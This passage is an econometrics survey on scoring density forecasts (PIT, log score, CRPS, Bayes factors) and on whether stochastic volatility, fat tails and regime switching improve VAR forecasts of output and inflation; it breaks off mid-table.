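The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole distribution. It is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the outcome:

zₜ = Fₜ(yₜ)

where Fₜ is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast. If the forecast gave a 30 percent chance of growth at or below the actual figure, the PIT is 0.3. Correct one-step forecasts produce PITs that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so a histogram of them is flat apart from sampling noise. Densities that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and densities that are too narrow produce peaks at both ends.

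Berkowitz (2001) proposed a test that turns each PIT into a normal variable, nₜ = Φ⁻¹(zₜ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the forecast density is itself normal, nₜ is just the forecast error divided by its forecast standard deviation. Under correct forecasts, the nₜ are independent standard normal draws. The test fits

nₜ = c + ρnₜ₋₁ + eₜ

and asks whether the data reject the joint hypothesis that c and ρ are zero and the variance of eₜ is 1. A model can pass on width and still fail. The normalised errors of one SV model's forecasts of the funds rate in Clark's study had a variance of 0.85, which is not significantly different from 1, but their autocorrelation of 0.49 led to a clear rejection.

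An outlier's size affects Berkowitz's test but not the histogram. An outcome six standard deviations above the centre adds one count to the last of the histogram's ten bars, as does an outcome 1.5 standard deviations above it. In Berkowitz's test, the larger outcome adds 36 to a sum of squares, which raises the estimated variance over 95 quarters by almost 0.4.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. A forecaster who issued the long-run distribution of growth every quarter would have correct coverage and a flat histogram without looking at any recent data. Berkowitz's test might detect the resulting autocorrelation, but comparing this forecast directly with a sharper one requires a score.

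### The log score and the CRPS

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number. The rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. The log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are both strictly proper.

The log score is ln f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the outcome. Higher is better with this definition, but Krüger and colleagues reverse the sign, and Clark's formula gives minus twice the log score. The log score is local, meaning it ignores the probabilities of values that did not occur. Two forecasts with a density of 0.2 at the outcome get the same score even if the remaining probability is close to the outcome in one and far from it in the other.

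The CRPS measures the distance between the forecast distribution and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term on the right is the average distance from the outcome, and the second is an allowance for spread. Lower is better. The CRPS is in the units of the variable and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single point. It rewards probability placed near the outcome as well as exactly on it. Krüger and colleagues regard the choice between this property and locality as ultimately subjective.

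The table scores a standard normal forecast and a t forecast with three degrees of freedom, both centred on zero.

| Outcome | Log score, normal | Log score, t | CRPS, normal | CRPS, t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 2 | −2.9 | −2.7 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| 6 | −18.9 | −6.1 | 5.44 | 5.20 |
| 20 | −200.9 | −10.8 | 19.44 | 19.18 |

The t forecast's log score is only 0.08 worse than the normal forecast's when the outcome is at the centre, but 12.8 better when the outcome is 6. If ordinary months follow the standard normal distribution, the t loses an average of 0.07 a month, so one outcome of 6 offsets the losses from about 185 ordinary months, or 15 years. On the CRPS, the t loses an average of 0.009 in an ordinary month and gains 0.23 when the outcome is 6, which offsets about two years of losses.

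The gap in the CRPS also stops growing. When the outcome is very far away, the average distance from it is almost the same under both forecasts, and only the allowance for spread differs. That allowance is 0.56 for the normal and 0.83 for the t, so the gap approaches 0.26 as the outcome becomes more extreme. The gap in the log score has no limit, so one extreme month can decide a ranking by log score but has far less influence on a ranking by CRPS.

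Models can then rank differently under the two scores. Carriero and colleagues found that SVO did better on log scores, while SVO-t did modestly better on CRPS at longer horizons. They attributed this partly to the log score's sensitivity to the tails. But the two comparisons also differed in other ways. The log scores covered all 16 series jointly, one month ahead, and included the pandemic, whereas the CRPS covered one series at a time, up to 24 months ahead, and stopped in 2017.

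### Cumulative log scores as Bayes factors

One-step log scores have a further interpretation when a forecaster adds them up. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the one-step densities is the joint density of all the outcomes in the evaluation period, given the data before it:

ln p(yₛ₊₁, …, y_T | y₁, …, yₛ) = sum over t from s + 1 to T of ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The difference between two models' summed log scores is the logarithm of a predictive Bayes factor, the factor by which the evaluation data multiply the odds of one model over the other. A difference of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

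A Bayes factor measures the evidence in the observed data, so it needs no assumption about what would happen in other samples. Carriero and colleagues used one because the 12 months from March 2020 were too few for inference about average accuracy.

A few months can account for most of the difference between two models' total scores. From January 1975 to February 2021, SVO-t outscored plain SV by 244 log points, but 222 of those points came from forecasts made in four of the 554 months, March to June 2020. A total over a long sample should therefore be reported with subtotals or a plot of the running sum.

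### Testing a difference in scores

To test whether one model's lead over another would persist, forecasters usually apply the Diebold–Mariano–West test. Let dₜ be the difference between the two models' scores in period t. Forecasters divide the average of dₜ by its standard error and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. Twelve-month-ahead forecasts made in successive months share 11 months of shocks, so their score differences are correlated, and the standard error must allow for this. Amisano and Giacomini (2007) developed a test of the same form for log scores.

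The theory behind Amisano and Giacomini's test requires estimation windows of fixed length, so that estimation error never disappears and the test compares whole forecasting methods, including that error. Clark therefore applied it only to models estimated on rolling 20-year windows. Carriero and colleagues tested CRPS differences with estimation samples that grew over time, so their significance levels are more approximate. They also made 64 comparisons between SVO-t and SV, of which about three would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance if the models were equally accurate.

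An outlier affects the test and a Bayes factor very differently. Suppose a fat-tailed model loses 0.07 in each of 119 months and gains 12.8 in one. Its cumulative lead is 4.5, which multiplies the odds in its favour by about 90. But the extreme month increases the standard error along with the average, so the test statistic is only 0.35. Even if the gain were a thousand times larger, the statistic would stay below 1. The month is therefore strong evidence for the fat-tailed model under the Bayes factor but not under the test, which accounts for the possibility that a single event may not recur.

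### Computing a score from simulated draws

There are three common ways to estimate the predictive density at the outcome from MCMC output.

The Gaussian approximation fits a normal density to the mean and variance of the simulated values. Krüger and colleagues show that the resulting log score depends only on those two moments. The score is still proper, but not strictly proper. Clark used this method and noted that most of the forecasts passed simple tests of normality. The method works poorly for fat-tailed forecasts. A t density with three degrees of freedom has a variance of 3. A normal density with that variance gives log scores of −1.47 for an outcome at the centre and −7.5 for an outcome at 6, compared with −1.00 and −6.1 for the t density. The approximation therefore removes much of the benefit that a test of a fat-tailed model is meant to detect.

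Kernel smoothing replaces each simulated draw with a narrow bell curve and averages the curves. The method works where there are many draws but fails far from any draw. With 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, a common rule sets the standard deviation of each curve at 0.27. If the largest draw is 3.2, the estimated log density at 6 is about −62, while the true value is −18.9.

The remaining method uses the parameter draws directly. Given one draw of the coefficients and next month's volatilities, the model implies a normal density with a known formula. The forecaster evaluates this density at the outcome for each of the M draws and averages:

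p̂(y) = (1/M) · sum over m of p(y | θₘ)

Krüger and colleagues recommend this approach. They tested the methods on simulated MCMC output from a known t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. Under the log score, averaging with 50 draws was typically more accurate than kernel smoothing with 20,000. Under the CRPS, 150 draws were enough for averaging to be more accurate. In forecasts of US GDP growth for 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014, averaging also gave the scores that varied least between repeated simulations. For the CRPS, using the simulated values directly is a good alternative because the score doesn't require a density.

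### Averaging over future outlier states

In outlier models, θₘ should leave out next month's outlier states, because the forecaster can average over them exactly, as described earlier. Simulating them instead can badly distort a joint score.

If two series have independent shocks, volatilities known to be 1 and an outlier probability of 1/48 each, and both outcomes are 20 units from the centre, exact averaging over each series' outlier state gives a joint log score of −17.9. In a simulation, a draw contains outliers in both series with probability 1/2,304, so about 65 percent of runs with 1,000 draws contain no such draw. The estimated score in those runs is about −209. This error would make SVO appear to forecast poorly in the months its outlier states are meant to handle. The t scales need no simulation either, because averaging over them gives the t density.

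### When the average itself is unreliable

Averaging the exact conditional densities still requires simulating the coefficients, covariances and volatilities. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that this simulation alone can make the estimated log score unreliable. At an extreme outcome, a few draws with unusual parameter values account for nearly all of the average, so the estimate varies greatly between runs.

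It is also biased. The average is right in expectation, but its logarithm is too low in expectation because the logarithm is a concave function. The bias is approximately

−Var(p̂) / (2p²)

where p is the true density. In a simple case with a known variance, a mean estimated from 100 observations and 1,000 independent draws, the standard error of p̂ is 22 percent of p for an outcome 20 standard deviations away. At 30 standard deviations it is about 250 percent.

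Gustafsson and Villani's remedy uses the chain rule in the other direction. The cumulative log score equals the log marginal likelihood of the full sample minus that of the training sample, where the marginal likelihood is the density of the data averaged over the prior. Estimating these two numbers replaces the separate estimate for each period. One way to compute them relies on an identity that holds for any parameter value θ*:

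p(yₜ | past) = p(yₜ | θ*, past) · p(θ* | past) / p(θ* | past and yₜ)

The outlier's density enters only through the first term, which has an exact formula. Only the two posterior densities at θ* have to be estimated by simulation, which is easy if θ* lies near the centre of the posterior.

They tested the method on a constant-variance BVAR of US GDP growth, inflation and the funds rate, with forecasts for the 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019. They used the log score to choose the overall tightness of the Minnesota prior. In five runs of 5,000 draws, the tightness chosen with the usual estimator ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. With the new estimator, it was 0.55 in four runs and 0.50 in the other.

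Much of the noise came from the third quarter of 1980, when the funds rate was far below the forecast. Even with 20,000 draws, the usual estimate for that quarter could differ by four or five log points between runs, and most estimates were too low. With t errors, the problem largely disappeared. In a comparison using 2,000 draws, the standard deviation of the estimated total score across runs was 0.54 for the usual method and 0.14 for the new one, which took about a tenth of the time.

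The bias is largest when a thin-tailed model is scored on an outlier, so it exaggerates the advantage of fat-tailed models. Carriero and colleagues used 1,000 draws, and this bias may account for part of the measured advantage of SVO and SVO-t over SV in spring 2020.

Gustafsson and Villani did not test the new method on models with SV, where thousands of log-volatilities make marginal likelihoods hard to estimate. The method was noisier than the usual estimator for a single quarter without an outlier. It also gives only the joint one-step score of all the series, so it can't score forecasts of inflation alone or of growth a year ahead.

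### Joint scores and scores for output and prices

A joint score covers every series in the model and their correlations. Suppose the forecast errors of two Treasury yields have a correlation of 0.9 and a model treats them as independent. The model loses an average of 0.83 a month on the joint log score, even if its density for each yield is exactly right. One model can therefore have a much higher joint score than another without forecasting any single series better.

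The lead may also come from series that the user doesn't care about. When Clark added SV to a BVAR, the joint log score one quarter ahead rose by 0.59, after conversion from Clark's scale. The separate scores rose by 0.44 for the funds rate, 0.11 for GDP growth, 0.09 for unemployment and 0.05 for inflation. These don't add up to 0.59 because the joint score also depends on the correlations. The joint density at the outcomes was 80 percent higher with SV, but the separate densities were only about 12 percent higher for growth and 5 percent higher for inflation. In Carriero and colleagues' system, only two of the 16 series are price indices. Evidence about output and prices therefore has to come from the separate scores for those series.

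### Real-time and revised data

Statistical agencies revise GDP and price data for years, while interest rates and unemployment hardly change after publication. The choice of which data release to score a forecast against therefore matters most for GDP and prices, the series of interest here.

The choice between real-time and revised data affects the forecast itself. In Clark's real-time data, revisions changed the estimated level of volatility for growth and inflation, though not its broad movements. Carriero and colleagues used the data as published in April 2021 for every forecast back to 1975, so their models had cleaner data than any forecaster had at the time. If a model reacts strongly to the latest observations, errors in them harm its forecasts more, and revised data hide this weakness.

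The forecaster must also decide which published figure counts as the outcome. Clark used the second available estimate, because a forecaster in 1985 could not have foreseen later changes in how the government measures output. The choice of estimate can change a ranking when the outcome is extreme. If a revision moves an outcome from 6 units to 4, the t forecast's lead over the normal forecast drops from 12.8 to 4.2 on the log score, but only from 0.23 to 0.20 on the CRPS.

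Real-time evaluation also rules out Gustafsson and Villani's shortcut, which relies on the chain rule. The chain rule requires each forecast to condition on the same past values that earlier forecasts were scored against, but data revisions change those values from one quarter to the next.

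## Does stochastic volatility improve density forecasts of output and prices?

Adding SV to a BVAR improved real-time density forecasts of US output growth and inflation one quarter ahead in both main early evaluations, whose forecasts end in 2008 and 2011. The gains for inflation lasted out to two years, but those for output mostly shrank at longer horizons. In UK data, the financial crisis turned the output gains into losses beyond one quarter.

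### Clark's test on US data

Clark's real-time forecasts run from the start of 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, at horizons of one and two quarters. For GDP growth and inflation in the GDP price index, Clark also forecasts the average rate over the next four quarters (one year ahead) and over the four quarters after that (two years ahead).

Clark's preferred model is a BVAR with unemployment, inflation and the funds rate measured as deviations from slow-moving trends, and with a prior on the long-run value of each series, such as 3 percent for GDP growth. Clark estimated it with a constant variance and with Cholesky SV, in both cases on the latest 20 years of data. Depending on the series, the 70 percent intervals one quarter ahead contained 73.7 to 90.5 percent of outcomes with a constant variance and 70.5 to 78.9 percent with SV. The table gives the percentages for growth and inflation.

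| Outcomes inside the 70% interval | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, constant variance | 85.3 | 89.4 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| GDP growth, SV | 70.5 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Inflation, constant variance | 73.7 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 84.1 |
| Inflation, SV | 71.6 | 72.3 | 79.3 | 79.5 |

The constant-variance intervals for growth were too wide at every horizon, and stochastic volatility brought their coverage close to 70 percent. The constant-variance intervals for inflation were about right one quarter ahead but too wide at longer horizons, where stochastic volatility corrected only part of the error.

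On Clark's scale, where lower is better, the joint log score for all four series fell from 8.526 to 7.345 for forecasts one quarter ahead. One year ahead, it fell by only 0.352, with a p-value of 0.393. The next table gives the gains on the usual scale, with p-values in brackets.

| Gain in log score from SV | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four series | 0.59 (0.000) | 0.40 (0.021) | 0.18 (0.393) | 0.32 (0.106) |
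| GDP growth | 0.11 (0.000) | 0.08 (0.068) | −0.01 (0.867) | 0.06 (0.325) |
| Inflation | 0.05 (0.037) | 0.06 (0.012) | 0.10 (0.024) | 0.11 (0.071) |

The gain for growth is clear one quarter ahead but disappears by one year. The gain for inflation is half as large one quarter ahead and doubles by the two-year horizon. The joint score does not show this difference because the funds rate accounts for most of the joint gain at short horizons and none of it at two years.

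How much of the gain comes simply from making the intervals narrower? If the errors are normal and the forecast's standard deviation is k times too large, the average loss on the log score is

ln k + 1/(2k²) − 1/2

For GDP growth one quarter ahead, coverage of 85.3 percent corresponds to a k of 1.4 and a loss of 0.09, which accounts for most of the gain from SV. For inflation, coverage of 73.7 percent corresponds to a k of only 1.08 and a loss of less than 0.01, yet SV raised the score by 0.05 and barely changed the point forecasts. The constant-variance intervals for inflation were therefore probably too wide in some years and too narrow in others, even though their width was about right on average.

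Stochastic volatility did not correct errors in the centre of the forecast. Clark's forecasts of GDP growth were too high for many consecutive quarters in the early 1990s, with or without stochastic volatility.

A forecaster may not need a VAR to benefit from SV. Clark also added SV to univariate models, which forecast each series only from its own past. For inflation, the univariate model with SV scored slightly higher than the BVAR with SV at all four horizons, by 0.01 to 0.02. For growth, the univariate model scored higher by 0.03 at one quarter, but the BVAR scored higher by 0.12 at one year and 0.21 at two years.

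### Can a rolling sample do the same work?

The constant-variance model in that comparison already excluded data more than 20 years old. Clark's scores also allow a comparison with a constant-variance model estimated on all data since 1961. The table shows how much each remedy adds to that model's log score.

| | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 20-year window | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
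| GDP growth, SV on all data | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| GDP growth, both | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Inflation, 20-year window | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Inflation, SV on all data | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Inflation, both | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The window improves inflation forecasts between a fifth and three fifths as much as SV does, and adding it to SV barely improves them further except at two years. For growth, the window helps about two fifths as much as SV one quarter ahead, but more than twice as much one year ahead.

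That exception probably has little to do with volatility. The constant-variance model estimated on all the data overpredicted growth one year ahead by an average of 0.55 percentage points, because the sample included decades of faster growth. The average error was 0.06 points with the 20-year window and 0.30 points with SV on all the data. The window corrected the centre of the density, but a forecaster could correct it in other ways and still use SV for the width.

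A rolling window also reacts slowly to changes in volatility. In 1995 it still contained the volatile years around 1980, and its intervals were much wider than those from SV. By late 2007 those years had dropped out, and over roughly the last decade of the evaluation the two methods gave fairly similar intervals. Most of SV's advantage came in the first half of the period, when it adapted sooner to the Great Moderation.

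The main limitation of Clark's evidence is that almost all of the forecasts come from a calm period that followed a volatile one, so any method that adapted to the change would have produced better density forecasts than a model with constant variances. Clark cites Jore, Mitchell and Vahey (2010), who obtained materially better real-time densities over a similar period just by allowing a few breaks in the variances. The forecasts also stop just before the worst quarters of the recession, so they do not test how well the model performs when volatility rises.

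### Which kind of changing variance works best?

Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models*, extended the US evaluation to the second quarter of 2011 and compared several ways of modeling changes in variance. They again used real-time data, but replaced the funds rate with the three-month Treasury bill rate and estimated every model on all the data since 1955. Their longer-horizon forecasts are for growth and inflation in a single quarter, so they are not directly comparable with Clark's four-quarter averages.

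The table shows the gain in average log score over a constant-variance VAR.

| | Growth, 1 quarter | Growth, 4 quarters | Growth, 8 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter | Inflation, 4 quarters | Inflation, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk SV | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Stationary SV, ρ = 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| SV with t errors, d = 10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
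| SV with drifting coefficients | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.35 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| GARCH | 0.08 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.29 |

Random-walk SV is the best overall, though its lead over SV with t errors comes entirely from inflation at longer horizons. Stationary SV does equally well for growth up to a year ahead but loses most of the inflation gain. Clark and Ravazzolo set ρ close to 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5 with a tight prior instead of estimating it, which is hard to do precisely in short macroeconomic samples. The lower values did worse for both series in most cases.

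The last two rows make GARCH and drifting coefficients look worse than they probably are. The SV models with fixed coefficients had a Minnesota prior, whereas the GARCH model had a prior centred on classical estimates from the data, which gave it less protection against fitting noise. The univariate results are a fairer test because those models have few coefficients to shrink. In them, GARCH raised the one-quarter score for growth by 0.17, compared with 0.20 for SV. For inflation, GARCH still did much worse, with a gain of 0.01 compared with 0.16 for SV.

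Drifting coefficients show the same contrast. In the univariate models, adding them to SV slightly improved forecasts of both series at every horizon. In the VAR, which has 68 coefficients, adding them made forecasts considerably worse at longer horizons. The prior on the initial coefficients had a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.2 for a first lag under the Minnesota prior. D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone, whose work Clark and Ravazzolo cite, found that drifting coefficients and SV together improved both point and density forecasts. The two findings are compatible if drifting coefficients help only with a tighter prior or a smaller model.

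Clark and Ravazzolo also tried a mixture-of-innovations model, but only in univariate form. Its coefficients and log-volatility stay fixed in most quarters and jump in a few, with the timing of the jumps estimated from the data. One quarter ahead, it scored 0.07 worse than a model with constant variance for growth and 0.17 worse for inflation.

### A better width or a better centre?

Comparing the change in the CRPS with the change in the root mean squared error of the point forecasts gives a rough idea of whether SV helps more through the width of the density or through its centre. If a model's errors and intervals both shrank by 10 percent, the CRPS would also fall by 10 percent, so a larger percentage fall in the CRPS than in the root mean squared error suggests that the width also fits better.

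| Percentage change from adding SV, US data to 2011 | Point forecast error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1 quarter, univariate | +1 | −11 |
| Growth, 1 quarter, VAR | −10 | −14 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter, univariate | −2 | −13 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter, VAR | −3 | −5 |
| Inflation, 8 quarters, VAR | −12 | −11 |

In the univariate models, nearly all the improvement one quarter ahead comes from the width of the forecast density. In the VAR, most of the improvement in growth forecasts comes with a more accurate centre, as does all of the improvement in inflation forecasts at eight quarters. SV gives volatile quarters less weight in estimating the coefficients, and a VAR has far more coefficients that can benefit. The lasting gains for inflation are therefore at least partly gains in point forecasting, which a constant-variance model with better coefficients might match.

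### What the financial crisis did to the gains

Clark and Ravazzolo also reported results for forecasts ending in 2007. The end date hardly matters for inflation. For growth eight quarters ahead, the gain from SV was 0.21 up to 2007 but only 0.06 once they included the crisis.

They traced the one-quarter-ahead scores through the recession to see why. Before the crisis, SV had narrowed the densities to match the low volatility of the Great Moderation, which raised its scores in most quarters. Those narrow densities then made the collapse in output even less probable than it was under a constant variance. The constant-variance model scored better for a few quarters, until the estimated volatilities had risen enough for SV to score better again. SV's disadvantage lasts longer at longer horizons, because a forecast made in early 2008 for early 2009 could not use the evidence that arrived in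 between.

This is much clearer in the UK forecasts, which run from 1990, when the Bank of England's real-time data begin, to the end of 2010.

| Gain from SV over a constant-variance VAR, UK | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, log score to 2007 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Growth, log score to 2010 | 0.36 | −0.14 | −1.19 | −1.15 |
| Growth, fall in CRPS to 2010 | 19% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
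| Inflation, log score to 2010 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Inflation, fall in CRPS to 2010 | 14% | 19% | 24% | 30% |

In four-quarter-ahead forecasts of UK growth, SV gained a total of about 24 log points up to the end of 2007, but lost about 120 over the next 12 quarters. SV still scores better at every horizon on the CRPS, which penalises extreme misses less. Given these results, a forecaster would choose SV if they cared about typical quarters, but might not if they cared mainly about the risk of a collapse.

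The scoring method probably exaggerates the loss. Clark and Ravazzolo used the Gaussian approximation, which removes the fat tails of random-walk SV at longer horizons, where they would have helped. Even with this scoring, a faster return to normal volatility would have reduced the loss, since stationary SV with ρ = 0.8 lost only 0.16 four quarters ahead.

UK inflation is the strongest case for SV in any of these tables, but much of the gain again comes from centring the density better, with point forecast errors 10 to 26 percent smaller under SV, depending on the horizon. The constant-variance VAR forecast UK inflation poorly, and its errors at eight quarters were almost two thirds larger than a univariate model's.

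### Larger systems

These tests used four series, although forecasters now often use 15 or more. Carriero and colleagues compared US VARs with constant variances, separate volatilities and a single common volatility. The common volatility improved point and density forecasts over constant variances in real-time tests with four and eight variables, and in a test with 15 variables that used revised data. The gains were about as large as those from separate volatilities, and sometimes larger.

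They repeated much of the analysis on revised UK data. The volatilities of different series moved together less than in the United States, which should favour giving each series its own volatility. But common stochastic volatility still improved on a constant variance by about as much as it did in the United States. Matching each series' volatility exactly therefore seems to matter less for forecasting than allowing the overall level of volatility to change.

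Clark and Ravazzolo report that Koop and Korobilis also found better point and density forecasts from larger VARs, using a shortcut that avoids simulating the volatilities. The shortcut updates the covariance matrix by exponential smoothing, so each period's estimate is a weighted average of the previous estimate and the latest squared errors and cross-products. With a weight of 0.96 on the previous estimate, for example, a shock's influence halves in 17 periods. Much like GARCH, this method treats volatility as a fixed function of past errors. Its success suggests that this feature alone does not explain the poor GARCH results in the four-variable VAR.

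Chan's comparison of marginal likelihoods complements these forecasting results. In it, Cholesky SV and factor SV beat common SV, mainly because their priors are more flexible. A marginal likelihood includes forecasts of the earliest periods, which depend mostly on the prior, so it is more sensitive to the prior than an evaluation that starts after 25 years of data. It also measures only one-step-ahead forecasts of all the series jointly, so it can't establish which form of SV best forecasts inflation a year ahead.

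More recent work on large systems often assumes SV. Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, compare a wide range of coefficient priors for US models. They find that no prior is best for every variable or throughout the evaluation period. Because all the models have SV, the comparison can't show whether SV improves forecasts.

### Do the gains survive data revisions?

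Using real-time data exposes a model to errors in first estimates of GDP and prices but does not correct for them. The latest available dataset combines repeatedly revised figures for old quarters with first estimates for recent ones, and a standard VAR treats them all as the same kind of data.

Suppose a model is estimated on mature data but used to forecast the first estimate of growth, and later revisions have a standard deviation of 1. If the revisions add new information unrelated to the first estimate, and errors in forecasting the first estimate have a standard deviation of 2, then errors measured with mature data have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. The model's intervals are therefore 12 percent too wide. If the revisions instead remove measurement error, and errors measured with mature data have a standard deviation of 2, then errors in forecasting the first estimate have a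 standard deviation of 2.24, and the intervals are 11 percent too narrow.

Clements and Galvão, in *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models under macroeconomic data uncertainty*, tested two ways of dealing with data revisions in US and UK data. One estimates the VAR on the figures available soon after each quarter, so that the model is fitted to predict first estimates from lightly revised data. This significantly improved density forecasts of output growth and inflation when the variance was constant, but did not help models with SV. Their simulations suggest that SV already compensates for some of the harm that revisions cause. A likely reason is that SV estimates the current variance mainly from recent quarters, whose data are also lightly revised.

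If choosing the right data improves constant-variance models but not SV models, part of the gain from SV in the earlier tests came from compensating for a data problem. A constant-variance model estimated on first-release data would have been harder to beat for output and inflation. Ordinary data revisions are too small to explain the change in coverage for growth in Clark's results, but the smaller one-quarter gain for inflation is more likely to reflect them.

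The other approach models the revisions explicitly, estimating the VAR on fully revised values and using a second set of equations to infer how the latest figures will be revised. Clements and Galvão added SV to this method, and the resulting model generally improved on the standard SV model for output growth and inflation. The improvements were mostly significant for the United States, but only at the one-year horizon for the United Kingdom.

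### Do Markov-switching variances do better?

The most recent challenge to SV comes from models whose variances jump between regimes. *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity* (Shang and Woźniak, 2026) forecasts ten US series one month ahead, starting from January 2016 and using data up to September 2025. The series include industrial production, consumer prices, interest rate spreads, credit, money and commodity prices.

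Older models of this type allow only two or three regimes. Shang and Woźniak allowed up to 20 and let the data leave some empty, so the variance can take many values. They also compared models in which all shocks share the same regimes to models in which each shock has its own. The table shows joint log scores relative to a model whose variance regimes change on dates fixed in advance.

| Variance model | Gain in joint log score per month |
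|---|---|
| Common regimes, up to 20 | 1.60 |
| SV | 0.76 |
| Common regimes, 2 | 0.57 |
| Separate regimes, up to 20 | 0.18 |
| Separate regimes, 2 | −4.78 |

The best switching model gave the outcomes a joint density about 2.3 times as high as SV did, while the two models' point forecasts were within 1 percent of each other. Allowing more regimes helped, which supports Karapanagiotidis's objection to models with only a few volatility levels, but only one of the four switching models beat SV.

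The lead over SV, about 97 log points over the 116 months, could also come from very few months. Shang and Woźniak attribute the poor score of the model with two separate regimes, roughly 600 points below its common-regime counterpart, to March 2020, April 2020 and March 2021. A single pandemic month could therefore have produced the whole lead. Common regimes would have had an advantage in spring 2020, when nearly all the variances rose at once.

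The SV model in this comparison may not be the strongest available, because it leaves the matrix B unrestricted and triangular versions scored higher in Shang and colleagues' quarterly forecasts. All the models also had normal shocks, with no fat tails or outlier states to absorb the pandemic months.

We can learn little about output and prices from this test, because Shang and Woźniak report only the joint score for all ten series, and industrial production and consumer prices may have contributed almost nothing to the differences. They also did not include a constant-variance model. Their benchmark even had a special regime for the six months from March 2020, which nobody could have specified before the pandemic. SV beat this benchmark, which is mildly favourable evidence for SV, but the result does not show how much SV has improved forecasts of output or inflation since 2011.

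## Do fat tails and outlier terms add accuracy once volatility is stochastic?

Student-t errors and outlier states help most in months with extreme shocks and at horizons of a year or more, where stochastic volatility (SV) alone does worst. One step ahead in ordinary times, SV with normal shocks usually scores about as well or slightly better. The long-horizon gains are larger for output and income than for consumer prices, and part of them only offsets accuracy lost by modeling volatility as a random walk.

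### US evidence up to 2011

In real-time quarterly tests, Clark and Ravazzolo found that plain SV did better overall than SV with t errors. Chiu, Mumtaz and Pinter (2015), in *Forecasting with VAR Models*, favoured fat tails, using revised monthly data from January 1959 to September 2011. Their VAR has 13 lags of four US series: growth in industrial production, consumer price inflation, the three-month Treasury bill rate and returns on the S&P 500. They estimated it with constant variance and with Cholesky SV, using both normal and t errors for each, and made 490 sets of forecasts from 1970 to 2010. They drew the same conclusions in the 2017 journal version.

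Over the full sample, t errors raised the log marginal likelihood by 408 when the variance was constant, but by only 33 when volatility was already stochastic. Adding stochastic volatility to a model with normal errors raised it by 1,094. Most of what looks like fat tails in a constant-variance model is therefore changing volatility. This is expected because pooling calm and volatile decades produces a fat-tailed scale mixture of normals, even if each shock is normal given its own variance. Industrial production shocks still had some fat tails with stochastic volatility, with estimated degrees of freedom of around four or five, while inflation shocks were close to normal.

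The next table gives the percentage gains in log score over the constant-variance model with normal errors.

| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, t errors only | 27 | 33 | 35 | 31 |
| Industrial production, SV only | 25 | −14 | −24 | 5 |
| Industrial production, both | 25 | 29 | 29 | 11 |
| Inflation, t errors only | 35 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| Inflation, SV only | 25 | 74 | 36 | 15 |
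| Inflation, both | 36 | 59 | 62 | 61 |

For industrial production, adding t errors to the SV model did not improve density forecasts one month ahead but improved them greatly at three and six months. The model with t errors and a constant variance did best at every horizon, so adding SV to t errors did not help. For inflation, the model with both SV and t errors did best at every horizon except three months. Point forecasts barely differed for industrial production, and for inflation they were slightly worse with both features than with SV alone.

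The recession of 2008 probably accounts for much of the gain in forecast accuracy for output. Industrial production fell by 4.3 percent in September 2008, about five and a half standard deviations below its average monthly growth. The three-month-ahead densities from the models with t errors reached that far, but those from both models with normal errors did not. Until then, the models that allow for fat tails or changing volatility had scored about equally.

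The size of the penalty is doubtful, however, because Chiu and colleagues estimated the densities by kernel smoothing, which is unreliable far from any simulated draw. In their UK results, the constant-variance model scored minus infinity after short-term interest rates jumped by four percentage points in July 1973. A normal density is never exactly zero, so the infinity must come from the estimation method. The same method would also exaggerate how poorly models with normal errors scored in September 2008.

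When Chiu and colleagues raised the prior mean of the degrees of freedom from 20 to 50, which favours shocks closer to normal, the twelve-month gain for industrial production in the model with both features rose from 11 to 31 percent. The six-month gain for inflation fell from 62 to 41 percent. Because a modest change in the prior can move these gains by about 20 percentage points, smaller differences between models are weak evidence that one forecasts better than another.

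### Canada, Germany, Britain and elsewhere

Chiu and colleagues repeated the exercise for three other countries. The contribution of t errors once volatility is stochastic is the gain from SV and t errors together minus the gain from SV alone.

| Percentage points added by t errors | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 0 | 43 | 53 | 7 |
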